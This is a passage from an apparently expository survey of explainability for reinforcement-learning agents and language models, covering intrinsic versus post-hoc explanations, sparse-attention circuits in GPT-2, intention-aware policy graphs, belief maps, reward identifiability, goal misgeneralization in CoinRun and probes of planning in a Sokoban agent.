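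This version fails all three tests. The predictor also learns what tends to happen after an action, whereas the built-in parts are the agent's own estimates. If an agent avoided high quality because it wrongly expected a stall, a good predictor would show that a stall was unlikely. An operator who wants to know what will happen may prefer the predictor, but explaining the bad decision requires the agent's mistaken estimate.

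### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can also study the internal workings of a network that nobody designed to be readable. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and components called attention heads carry information from one token to another. A *circuit* is a small set of components responsible for a particular behaviour.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, uses to copy a sequence of letters. They gave it one prompt that leads to the right letter and an altered prompt that leads to a wrong one. For each attention head, they replaced its activity on the first prompt with its activity on the altered prompt and measured how far the model's preference for the right letter fell. After ranking the heads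 by this drop, they needed 61 of them to account for 90% of the preference.

Such a circuit passes the source test because it consists of parts that produce the output, but it fails the other two tests. Some circuit studies pass the source test only in part. Draye and colleagues, for example, also used transcoders, which are extra networks trained to imitate parts of the model using more readable features. A diagram made with transcoders therefore describes an imitation as well as the model.

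Their main contribution was to change the model. They placed a gate on every link through which attention can carry information between two tokens, and continued training with the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{l}\mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{CE}\le\tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, CE is the model's error in predicting the next token, and $\tau$ is the largest error allowed. When the error is below $\tau$, training increases the pressure to close gates.

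GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention links, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44%. The target errors were slightly higher than the original ones, at 3.50 versus 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 versus 2.25 for OLMo. The copying circuit in GPT-2 shrank from 61 heads to 9. Across the other tasks, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

The constraint came after the original training, yet it shaped the machinery that now produces the output. Timing alone would make the result post-hoc, while the title of the paper calls it intrinsic. The title is reasonable for the attention links of the new model, but the researchers left the other components dense and warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. (Weight-sparse and concept-based language models are other attempts to build in readability.)

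The new circuits are also weak evidence about how the old model works, because two models can give the same answers but compute them differently. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained one ordinary and one sparse model to add two-digit numbers. Both gave correct sums, but the ordinary model spread information across all the tokens, while the sparse one used the digits to be added and then, if necessary, the carried digit.

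| Case | Timing: did training produce it? | Source: is it part of what decides? | Constraint: was the model made readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree trained as the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree with thousands of nodes, used as the policy | Yes | Yes | In form but not in size |
| VIPER tree explaining the original network | No | No | No |
| Small VIPER tree running in the network's place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
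| Causal model learned alongside the StarCraft agent | Yes | No | No |
| Reward decomposition built in from the start | Yes | Yes | Only the final sum |
| Reward decomposition added by retraining | Only in the retrained agent | Only in the retrained agent | Only the final sum |
| Reward decomposition by a separate predictor | No | No | No |
| Circuit in an ordinary language model | No | Yes, unless it relies on an imitation | No |
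| Attention links made sparse after training | Only in the later training | Yes, in the new model | Only the attention |

A language model's written reasoning is harder to place, because the text comes before the action but may not influence it.

### Model-specific and model-agnostic methods

The terms *model-specific* and *model-agnostic* add to the confusion. A model-specific method works only on certain kinds of model, while a model-agnostic method works on any. Puiutta and Veith say that this division usually coincides with the one between intrinsic and post-hoc. A set of university lecture slides, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, uses the heading "Intrinsic vs. model-agnostic", as if the two were opposites.

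There is some basis for pairing intrinsic explanations with model-specific methods. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter in an earlier edition of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, says that interpreting an intrinsically readable model is always model-specific. Reading the weights, for example, works on a linear model but not on a decision tree. But a model-specific method can also be post-hoc. The search for circuits in GPT-2 is model-specific because it relies on attention heads, yet it explains a finished model that nobody built to be readable.

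A model-agnostic method can also give the same answer as reading the model directly. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features, are usually considered model-agnostic. *Methods Overview*, from the current edition of the same textbook, shows that for a linear model one can calculate them from the weights. Suppose a driving agent computes a braking score that rises by 2 for each unit of speed. If the car is travelling at 8 units and the average is 5, the formula the agent uses to decide gives speed a Shapley value of 2 × (8 − 5), or 6, which is speed's contribution to the difference from the average score.

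Saulières therefore treats the two distinctions as separate. The term "model-agnostic" can also be loose. Patel and colleagues use it for their predictor, which works with any fixed policy, but they feed the predictor the policy network's internal representation of the state because this makes the rewards easier to learn.

### Readable to whom, and at what size

The constraint test depends on what "readable" means, and Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it will settle on a unique solution.

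Simulatability depends on size. For the pole-balancing task known as cart-pole, VIPER found a sufficient tree with three nodes (one question and two possible actions), which anyone can keep in mind. Nobody could keep the running robot's 9,757-node tree in mind, but following one decision through it is much less work. If the tree were evenly balanced, each path would contain only 12 or 13 questions. Lipton suggests separating simulatability based on a model's total size from simulatability based on the work needed for a single output. A large tree can thus offer a readable local explanation without a readable global one. *Methods Overview* would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as very short trees, "if at all".

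*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) deals with the problem by capping the depth of its decision trees. Any such cap is a judgement about how deep a tree people can understand, although Lipton argues that human limits restrict how much people can disagree about this.

Decomposability also depends on the reader's knowledge. The inputs to VIPER's Pong tree include the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. An engineer may understand a test on jerk that means nothing to a player. Familiar inputs can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model that predicts flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether old age is also an input.

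*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three senses as levels, so that a simulatable model is always also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definition, the three-node tree is a counterexample. Anyone can simulate it, but it was fitted to imitate a neural network, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their fitting procedure lacks the theoretical guarantees of the method it adapts. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses "algorithmic transparency" differently, to mean that the path from input to output is open to inspection. This definition makes the levels easier to defend, but it no longer covers how training produced the model.

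### The definition used from here on

As in the Pac-Man examples, an explanation is *intrinsic* if it is part of the structure that makes the agent's decisions, and the designers made that structure readable. It is *post-hoc* if a separate procedure produces it for a model that wasn't built to provide it. Timing alone is a poor guide, because designers can rebuild a trained model to make it readable, and a separate explainer can learn alongside an agent.

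By this definition, a circuit found in ordinary GPT-2 is post-hoc, even though it consists of the model's real parts. In the sparse version, the pattern of open attention links is intrinsic. The sparsity constraint made the copying circuit smaller, but this nine-head circuit is still largely post-hoc because the researchers had to find it by replacing activity and ranking heads.

Whether an explanation is intrinsic or post-hoc depends on which system it explains and who is reading it. For example, VIPER's 769-node decision tree for playing Pong imitates a neural network. The tree gives intrinsic explanations of its own individual moves to a reader who understands its inputs, but it is a post-hoc explanation of the network.

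## Explanations that cite an agent's goals

If Pac-Man turns right, a saliency map might show that he turned because of a bright patch of pixels near the edge of the screen. A goal-directed explanation would be that he turned to reach the power pill. Both can be correct, since the patch may be the pill, but they support different predictions. The goal implies that Pac-Man would have turned left if the pill had been on the left, while the map implies only that moving the pill would have affected his choice in some way.

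Researchers also call goal-directed explanations *teleological* or *telic*, from the Greek word for an end. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cook who puts a pot on the hob. If someone asks why, the cook will talk about wanting pasta carbonara, not about the water in the pot or the free hob, although both mattered.

### How people explain what others do

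In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. The viewers described the shapes as if they were people, with intentions, emotions and personalities. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviews this experiment and the research that followed, and argues that explainable AI should build on what social scientists know about explanation.

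Much of that research comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle. In Malle's account, people call an action intentional if the actor wanted an outcome, believed that the action would achieve it, and had the skill and awareness to carry it out. They explain intentional actions in three ways and unintentional behaviour in a fourth.

| Kind of explanation | What it cites | Pac-Man example |
|---|---|---|
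| Reason | What the actor wanted and believed | He wanted the power pill and believed it was on the right |
| Causal history of reasons | The background that gave the actor those reasons | His designers rewarded him for eating power pills |
| Enabling factor | What allowed the action to succeed | The ghosts were too far away to cut him off |
| Mere cause | What produced unintentional behaviour | The program made a random move, as it sometimes does while learning |

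Reasons make up about three in four explanations of intentional behaviour, according to work by Malle cited in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024). Miller reports that Kashima and colleagues found that people prefer to mention desires over beliefs, and leave out beliefs already obvious to the listener.

People also seem to want explanations of a machine's behavior to cite its purpose. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) reports that participants in a study of 14 driving scenarios rated explanations by purpose well above counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened if something had been different. How purposeful an explanation seemed was the best predictor of how good and trustworthy participants found it. Whether they thought a person or a computer was driving made no difference.

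These findings concern plausibility. Miller notes that beliefs and desires may not really cause human behaviour either, and says everyday psychology "describes how we think we think". If people trust an explanation more because it mentions a purpose, they may also trust one that mentions the wrong purpose.

### Data-driven and goal-driven explanation

Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, divide explainable AI into two branches. In *data-driven* explanation, researchers try to make sense of a black box's decision, given the input data. In *goal-driven* explanation, they aim to build agents and robots that can explain their behaviour to a lay user, who can then form an idea of the agent's goals and beliefs. Anjomshoae and colleagues warn that users who get no explanation will make one up, which can be dangerous around robots. Sado, Loo and colleagues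 (2023), in *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots*, use the same division.

In both reviews, "goal-driven" describes the kind of system and its audience, not the content of the explanation. The 62 papers in the 2019 review therefore include Amir and Amir's paper on clips of high-stakes moments. These clips are not goal-directed explanations because they don't specify a goal.

Post-hoc methods can also produce goal explanations, which need not come from the agent itself, although the division between data-driven and goal-driven explanations can suggest otherwise. Anjomshoae and colleagues found post-hoc explanations in four of their 62 papers. Sado and colleagues sort goal-driven methods into "transparent" and "post-hoc" ones. One of their post-hoc examples intercepts events while a group of agents is running, records each agent's knowledge, actions and goals, and turns the record into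 sentences.

### Programs that store their goals

A *belief-desire-intention* agent uses human-readable symbols to represent its beliefs about the world, the outcomes it desires and the plans it has committed to. It chooses actions by reasoning over these symbols. This was the most common named design in the 2019 review, with nine papers.

A Pac-Man player of this kind might have the belief "power pill two steps to the right", the goal "eat ghosts" and the plan "get the power pill, then chase the nearest ghost". According to Sado and colleagues, such agents typically explain their actions using a log of their past mental states and actions. When a user asks about an action, an algorithm picks out the beliefs and goals behind it. If the user asked why the player turned right, the answer would be "to get the power pill, so that I can eat ghosts".

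This explanation is goal-directed and intrinsic. The stored goal is part of what selects the action, and deleting it would make Pac-Man abandon the plan. However, the algorithm has to leave out most of the log, so it can omit something the user needed. And if a neural network supplies the beliefs by looking at the screen, the explanation can cite "I believed there was a pill on the right" but cannot explain how the network arrived at that belief.

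Explicit goals can also explain why an agent changed its mind. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) gives a formal example of a rescue drone. Its top goal is to reach a destination, and its second is to visit a waypoint on the way. There is a storm at the waypoint, but at first only the controller knows this. The drone cannot fly to a place where it knows there is a storm, and its intentions are the goals it can still achieve together, taken in order of priority. Under these rules, if the controller warns the drone, it gives up the waypoint and takes the other route. One can then trace the lost intention to the warning. This explanation is close to what Malle calls a causal history of reasons.

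### Intention-aware policy graphs

Most current agents have no stored list of goals. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues try to recover something similar from behaviour alone. Their method needs recordings of what the agent did in which situations, but no access to its network or reward function. The explanations are therefore post-hoc but still goal-directed.

The method first groups all moments with the same description into one state. The researchers tested it on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and serve onion soup, and described each moment with readable predicates, such as what the agent is holding, whether the pot is empty, and which way the serving counter lies.

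They then count, across 1,500 recorded games, how often the agent takes each action in each state, $P(a\mid s)$, how often that action leads to each next state, $P(s'\mid a,s)$, and how often the agent is in each state, $P(s)$. The result is a *policy graph*, a network of states joined by arrows labelled with probabilities.

Next, a person proposes goals that the agent might have. Each goal, called a *desire*, consists of a set of states $S_d$ and an action $a_d$ to perform in those states. For instance, the desire to serve soup is the action "interact" in any state where the agent is holding soup and facing the serving counter.

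The agent's *intention* to fulfil a desire is the probability that it will do so, starting from its present state:

$$I_d(s)=\sum_{q\in T(s,d)}P(a_d\mid \text{last state of }q)\,P(q)$$

Here $T(s,d)$ is the set of all routes $q$ that lead from $s$ to a state in $S_d$ without fulfilling the desire along the way. $P(q)$ is the probability of route $q$, the product of the probabilities of its steps. There may be infinitely many routes because an agent can revisit states. The program therefore works backwards from $S_d$ and ignores negligible contributions.

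### A three-state example

In an invented example, 240 recordings show Pac-Man in one corner of the maze. Each ends when he eats the power pill or a ghost catches him.

| State | Times recorded | What Pac-Man did next |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the pill | 240 | Went right and arrived beside the pill (180); went left and a ghost began to chase him (60) |
| Beside the pill | 200 | Ate it (160); backed away and a ghost began to chase him (40) |
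| Chased | 100 | Ran for the pill and got beside it (20); ran for the pill but the ghost caught him (80) |

The desire is to eat the pill when beside it. From there, Pac-Man eats it straight away with probability 0.8. He may also back away, escape the ghost, return and then eat it, which adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.032. Further rounds add very little, bringing the total to 0.83. When he is being chased, he has a 0.2 chance of returning to the pill, so his intention is 0.2 × 0.83, or 0.17. When he is far from the pill, his intention is 0.75 × 0.83 + 0.25 × 0.17, or 0.67. This matches the recordings, in which he ate the pill in 160 of 240 runs.

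Someone has to decide how high the number must be to count as an intention. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call this cut-off the *commitment threshold*. If it is 0.5, Pac-Man intends to eat the pill in the "far" and "beside" states, which make up 81% of the recorded moments, and his average probability of success from those states is 74%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 leaves only the "beside" state. The average probability of success rises to 83%, but the method accounts for only 37% of the moments.

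The graph can also explain single actions. If Pac-Man goes right from the "far" state, his intention to eat the power pill rises from 0.67 to 0.83, so the answer to "why did he go right?" is "to eat the power pill". Going left lowers it to 0.17. The method would therefore class the move left as unintentional, but only in relation to the listed desires. Pac-Man may have had a desire that was not listed, such as catching a blue ghost.

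An agent can have a low intention score even when it is trying to fulfil the desire. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a doctoral paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, points out that the score depends on both the agent's choices and what its surroundings allow. Pac-Man always runs for the pill when a ghost chases him, yet scores only 0.17. If slower ghosts let him escape 60 times out of 100, his score would rise to 0.55 and pass the 0.5 threshold without any change in his policy. Montese proposes comparing the score with the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. For the chased Pac-Man, this maximum is 0.2, so 0.17 means he is doing nearly all he can. Far from the pill, the maximum is 1, so his score of 0.67 leaves more room for other motives or mistakes.

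The results also depend on the predicates. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of an agent at a traffic light that always goes up on green and left on yellow. Suppose the light is green 5% of the time and yellow 50%. If the predicates do not distinguish green from yellow, the agent appears to go up only one time in eleven, and the graph does not show that it always goes up on green.

### The driving application

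*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 830 recorded drives, each about 20 seconds long, from nuScenes, a public dataset of an autonomous vehicle in city traffic. It describes the states with eleven predicates, such as the car's speed and whether a pedestrian is ahead. Its list of desires includes safe behaviour, such as braking for pedestrians at a crosswalk, and unsafe behaviour, such as driving past a stop sign.

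With a threshold of 0.5, they could attribute at least one intention to the car 75.7% of the time, and they estimated a 92.0% probability that the car would fulfil it. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the car rarely had any of the listed intentions apart from lane keeping, which is very easy to satisfy as defined. The definition requires the car to be moving forward in its lane with no turn coming up, and then to go straight, accelerate or brake. A car on an open road will do one of these almost regardless of its goal.

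The rarer intentions are more informative. The car intended to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk only 1.0% of the time, and it fulfilled that intention in 83.6% of those cases. The researchers suggest that in the remaining cases it may have steered around people or ignored those who were not in its lane.

They also examined a single scene in which another vehicle cuts in without signalling while the car is changing lanes, and the car brakes. Shortly before, the car's intention to keep its lane was 0.993. When it had nearly stopped, its strongest intention was to change lanes to the right, at 0.589. When the researchers queried the graph about why the car would brake, the answer was that braking furthered a lane change to the *left*, because it had a 0.2 probability of raising that intention by 0.008.

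This is useless as an explanation of an emergency stop. The researchers recognise that the car was probably avoiding a collision, but avoiding collisions was not on their list of desires. Montese's doctoral paper illustrates the method with the same scene and gives a much better answer, that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. The 2025 analysis could have given this answer only if that desire had been on the list.

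The scene also shows an advantage of building explanations from counts. The graph registered the original lane change late, and the researchers could trace the delay to a lane divider missing from the dataset's map.

### Dennett's defence of attributing goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of saying that a car or a Pac-Man player intends something because of how it behaves. He described three ways to predict what a system will do. For a chess computer, one could calculate the physics of its circuits (the *physical stance*) or work through its program (the *design stance*). It is usually far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and ask what a sensible player would do in its position (the *intentional stance*). On Dennett's view, if this last strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour across many situations, the system really does have beliefs and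 desires, and nothing further is required inside it.

Anjomshoae and colleagues use "intentional stance" for people's tendency to treat objects as if they were human. Dennett meant something more demanding, a strategy that can fail. For example, physics already predicts that a stone will lie still, so treating the stone as an agent that wants to do so adds nothing. Policy graphs suit Dennett's version well because they measure how often the attributed goal comes about. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues defend their method similarly. They concede that some agents may have no explicit intentions, and argue for judging an attribution by whether it is useful, reliable and understandable.

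The main objection is that a goal can predict behaviour without being represented anywhere inside the agent. In Dennett's example, the designer of one chess program criticised a rival program by saying that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the rival's play, but nothing in that program corresponded to the thought. Similarly, we can predict that Szita and Lőrincz's Pac-Man player will run from a nearby ghost by assuming that he wants to stay alive, but the list that controls him contains only a rule to flee when the ghost is fewer than four steps away. Staying alive mattered to the people who designed the game and affected which rules the learning process chose.

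Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also tested an agent that picks its Overcooked moves at random and so has no goals. Their method still attributed intentions to it in a few states, where random moves were likely to fulfil a desire eventually. The agent spent less than 0.1% of its time in these states, so the overall figures showed that it was aimless. But someone who looked only at one of those states would have received a confident explanation citing an intention the agent did not have.

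Whether an agent represents a goal can affect what it does when circumstances change. Miller reports Heider's view that the mark of intentional action is that a person who cannot reach a goal one way will try another. Romeo would climb or knock down a wall built between him and Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn towards a magnet would stop at the wall. Similarly, two Pac-Man players might always go right along a certain corridor to a power pill, one because it stores the pill as a goal and plans a route to it, and the other because it has a fixed rule to go right in that corridor. Their recordings are identical, and so are their policy graphs. If someone blocks the corridor, the planner will look for another route and the rule-follower will run into the wall. Nobody could predict this difference from the graphs, because they contain no information about situations that never occurred in the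 recordings.

The gap also matters for assigning blame. Montese and colleagues hope their method will help hold vehicles accountable, and report that the car showed an intention to ignore a stop sign 3.2% of the time. By their definition, this means the car was likely to be near a stop sign and do something other than brake or stop. A car that detected the sign and drove on would get the same score as one whose cameras missed it. Miller notes that the law and the rules of sport punish intentional rule-breaking more harshly than unintentional rule-breaking, but the score cannot distinguish between them.

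Despite this objection, the attributions can still be used to predict the agent's behavior in the kinds of situation that the recordings cover. A passenger can use them to predict what the car will probably do next without knowing what is inside it. But an engineer who wants to know why the car drove past a stop sign needs evidence about its internal processing, such as whether it detected the sign.

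## Whether an agent's goal can be recovered after training

Researchers can use a policy graph to infer an agent's goals from recordings made after training. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that this is too late. They say an explanation should give the *intended outcome* of an action, meaning the future states the agent expects to follow from it. They offer a proof that, in general, nobody can recover those states from an agent that learned only Q-values, and they conclude that designers have to collect this information during training.

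### Two futures with the same value

The proof uses a game with two moves and no discounting. The agent first goes up to state $s_1$ or down to state $s_2$, with no reward for either. It then goes up or down again and collects a reward, and the game ends.

| First move | Leads to | Reward for then going up | Reward for then going down | Q-value of the first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | $s_1$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
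| Down | $s_2$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that has learned the game perfectly values both first moves at 2. It might expect to go up twice or down twice, and a value of 2 fits either plan.

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is a second record, the *belief map*. For each action $a$ in each state $s$, the map $H(s,a)$ lists how many times the agent expects to be in every state and take every action from then on, with later visits counting for less. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the map:

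$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma H(s',a^*)-H(s,a)\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a list with a 1 for the present state and action and zeros everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state $s'$. This is the ordinary Q-learning rule with a count of visits in place of the reward. A belief map is *consistent* with the Q-values if multiplying the expected visits by the rewards gives the Q-value back:

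$$\sum_{x,u}H(s,a)[x,u]\;R(x,u)=Q(s,a)$$

The term $H(s,a)[x,u]$ is the expected number of times that the agent will take action $u$ in state $x$. For the small game, a fully trained agent has these two maps for its first move (the table omits the two moves worth 1, which it never expects to make):

| | Start, up | Start, down | $s_1$, up | $s_2$, down | Visits times rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
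| Reward | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | |
| Belief map for going up | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Belief map for going down | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The totals are equal, as before, but the maps show two different futures.

The two records also agree during training, while both are still wrong. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, everything starts at zero, and the agent goes up twice in each of its first two games. After the first game, it values the second move at 1. Its map for that move contains half a visit, which multiplied by the reward of 2 also gives 1. In the second game, the value of the first move rises to 0.5, and its map now contains a quarter of a visit to the move with a reward of 2, which also gives 0.5. The proof of consistency generalises this example. Both records start at zero and every update mixes old and new in the same proportions, so they always agree.

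In a blackjack experiment, Yau and colleagues examined two agents that held cards worth 7 against a dealer's 5. One had trained well, while the other had learned from a small, fixed store of past hands. For each agent, they compared the belief map for taking another card with a *forward simulation*, which runs the finished agent repeatedly from the same position and counts the states it reaches. The poorly trained agent's expectations differed from its simulated future. It expected to go bust more often than the well-trained agent did, which explains why it stopped taking cards too early. The belief map revealed this reason, which a simulation would tend to hide because an agent that stops early seldom goes bust.

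They also found a real case of two plans with equal values. In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, the maps for the best and second-best moves showed different routes that were equally good.

### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that no general method can work from a value alone. Someone with the full Q-table and the rules of the game has more information. In the small game, the table gives 2 for going up from $s_1$ and 1 for going down, so an agent that has gone up once will go up again. Simulating the agent from each first move gives the same two futures as the belief maps. Only the first move remains uncertain, because it depends on how the agent breaks ties. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to help explain reinforcement learning agents, relies on this kind of simulation because simulation needs no retraining. However, this approach requires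 a simulator, which may not exist for a real-world task.

But a simulation shows what the agent will do, which can differ from what training led it to expect. Suppose, as an invented variation, that engineers train a second agent in a version of the small game where going up leads to $s_2$ and going down leads to $s_1$. This agent ends up with the same Q-table as the first, so the two have the same simulated futures in the original game. Yet their belief maps would differ, because the first agent learned that going up leads to $s_1$ and the second learned that it leads to $s_2$. No analysis of the finished Q-tables could tell the two agents apart.

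Some information is lost, then, but the explanation doesn't have to be part of the agent. Belief maps play no part in choosing moves, and anyone with a complete log of the training steps could compute them afterwards by repeating the updates. The theorem is a good argument for keeping training records, which is a weaker requirement than building the agent to be readable.

The guarantee of consistency also does not hold for deep networks. Yau and colleagues use one network for the Q-values and another for the belief map. Both start with random weights, so their outputs disagree from the beginning and the first step of the proof fails. The later steps would fail too, because adjusting a network for one state changes its outputs for others. The researchers still obtained informative maps from networks in their experiments, but they warn that such a map could attribute an intention the agent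 does not have and, in extreme cases, lead people to hold the wrong party accountable.

The size of belief maps is another obstacle. A complete table for the taxi game, which has 500 states and six actions, would have nine million entries. Towers and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had shown this kind of decomposition to work in complex environments. A possible solution is to record expectations about a few human concepts instead of every state. A chess agent could then explain a move by its expectation of pinning a piece later. This would make the maps smaller, but someone would have to choose the concepts.

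### Behaviour that fits many goals

Even a perfect record of what an agent expects would not be enough to identify its goal. If an agent expects to reach a wall with a coin beside it, the record will include both the wall and the coin. Multiplying expected visits by rewards shows which of the two the designers rewarded, but the agent may have learned to pursue the other.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified its central difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. They suggested heuristics for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

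Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much each kind of evidence reveals about the reward, assuming unlimited data. A full set of Q-values, together with the rules of the environment, determines the average reward for each action in each state. In the small game, for example, going up from the start is worth 2 and the best move after it is also worth 2, so the first move itself must earn nothing. Optimal behaviour reveals much less, since the agent would play exactly the same way if the two rewards of 2 became 100. Recordings of optimal behaviour reveal less still, because they contain little information about states that the agent avoids.

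This ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, but it can matter a great deal when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. One reward function gives 2 in either case, and another gives 4 for A and 0 for B. Both average 2, so they produce identical Q-values. If the action later leads to A every time, the first function gives 2 and the second gives 4. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics change, a reward function that fitted the old Q-values perfectly can imply any average reward.

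Watching an agent in several environments would reduce this kind of ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe another kind that would remain. They were concerned with inferring what humans want, but their argument applies to any policy. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into a policy $\pi$ with more or less competence:

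$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. A Pac-Man player that eats every pill may want pills and be good at getting them. It may hate pills and be so incompetent that it always does the opposite of what it should. Or it may want nothing and have a planner that produces the same moves whatever the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not help to recover its goal. The planner that ignores its reward is very simple to describe once the policy is known, so it will usually be simpler than a realistic account with separate goals and biases. The player that hates pills is about as simple as the one that loves them, since flipping two signs turns a description of one into a description of the other. The formal result depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable"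 programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely, but the examples do not seem to depend on the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one has to assume something about how rational the agent is, and that this assumption cannot be derived from its behaviour.

Even if we assume that an agent is competent, there are limits to what we can infer from its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the agent is guided by a model of the world, and derive bounds on how well its past behaviour can predict what it will do in new environments. Behaviour can reveal more about an agent's beliefs when its goals are known. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that succeed at a large enough range of multi-step goals. If the observer already knows which goals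 such an agent is pursuing, an algorithm can extract from its policy alone how likely each action is to lead to each outcome in its environment.

### The agent that seemed to want the coin

Engineers usually know what reward an agent was trained on, but they may not know what goal it learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the video game CoinRun. The agent's character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

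Counting how often the agent got the coin would not have exposed this. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, reports that an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent was therefore mostly picking up coins that happened to be on its way.

Moving the coin ruled out one goal but left at least two others possible, moving right and reaching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, which supports the idea that the agent had learned to move right.

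The agent's value estimates suggested a different goal. The agent had two parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates how good each state is and helps train the actor. The critic gave the highest values to states just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An explanation based on the critic would therefore have wrongly identified the wall as the actor's goal. A belief map learned alongside such a critic could have the same fault. The agents that Yau and colleagues studied avoid this problem because they choose moves directly from their Q-values.

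An observer can easily describe an agent's goal in the wrong terms. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. An observer who said during training that the agent was looking for the yellow line would have been accurate, but would have missed that only the colour mattered much.

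Training on more varied levels helps the agent learn the intended goal. When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent was much more likely to pursue the coin in the test levels. But designers can only separate the coin from the wall in training if they have thought of the wall as a possible goal.

### Plans and goals inside the network

The theorem about values assumes that only the values can be examined, but a neural network does a lot of computation before it outputs a value or a move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in this computation. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. They did not give the agent a model of the game or a planning procedure.

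The researchers used *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. They trained the probes on 3,000 recorded games. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board, so the activity contained information about the future that a simple classifier could not compute from the board alone.

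The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first traced a short, impossible route and then switched to a longer one. The probes can therefore detect a plan that the agent considers and drops, which a recording of its moves would not contain. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the arrows became more accurate.

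A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To check for this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. For squares on the short route, they shifted the agent's internal activity in the direction that the probe associates with "never", and they added the signal for the first step of the long route. The agent then walked the long way and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered. Similar edits made it push a box the long way in 56% to 81% of cases. Edits of about the same size from random probes succeeded in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels.

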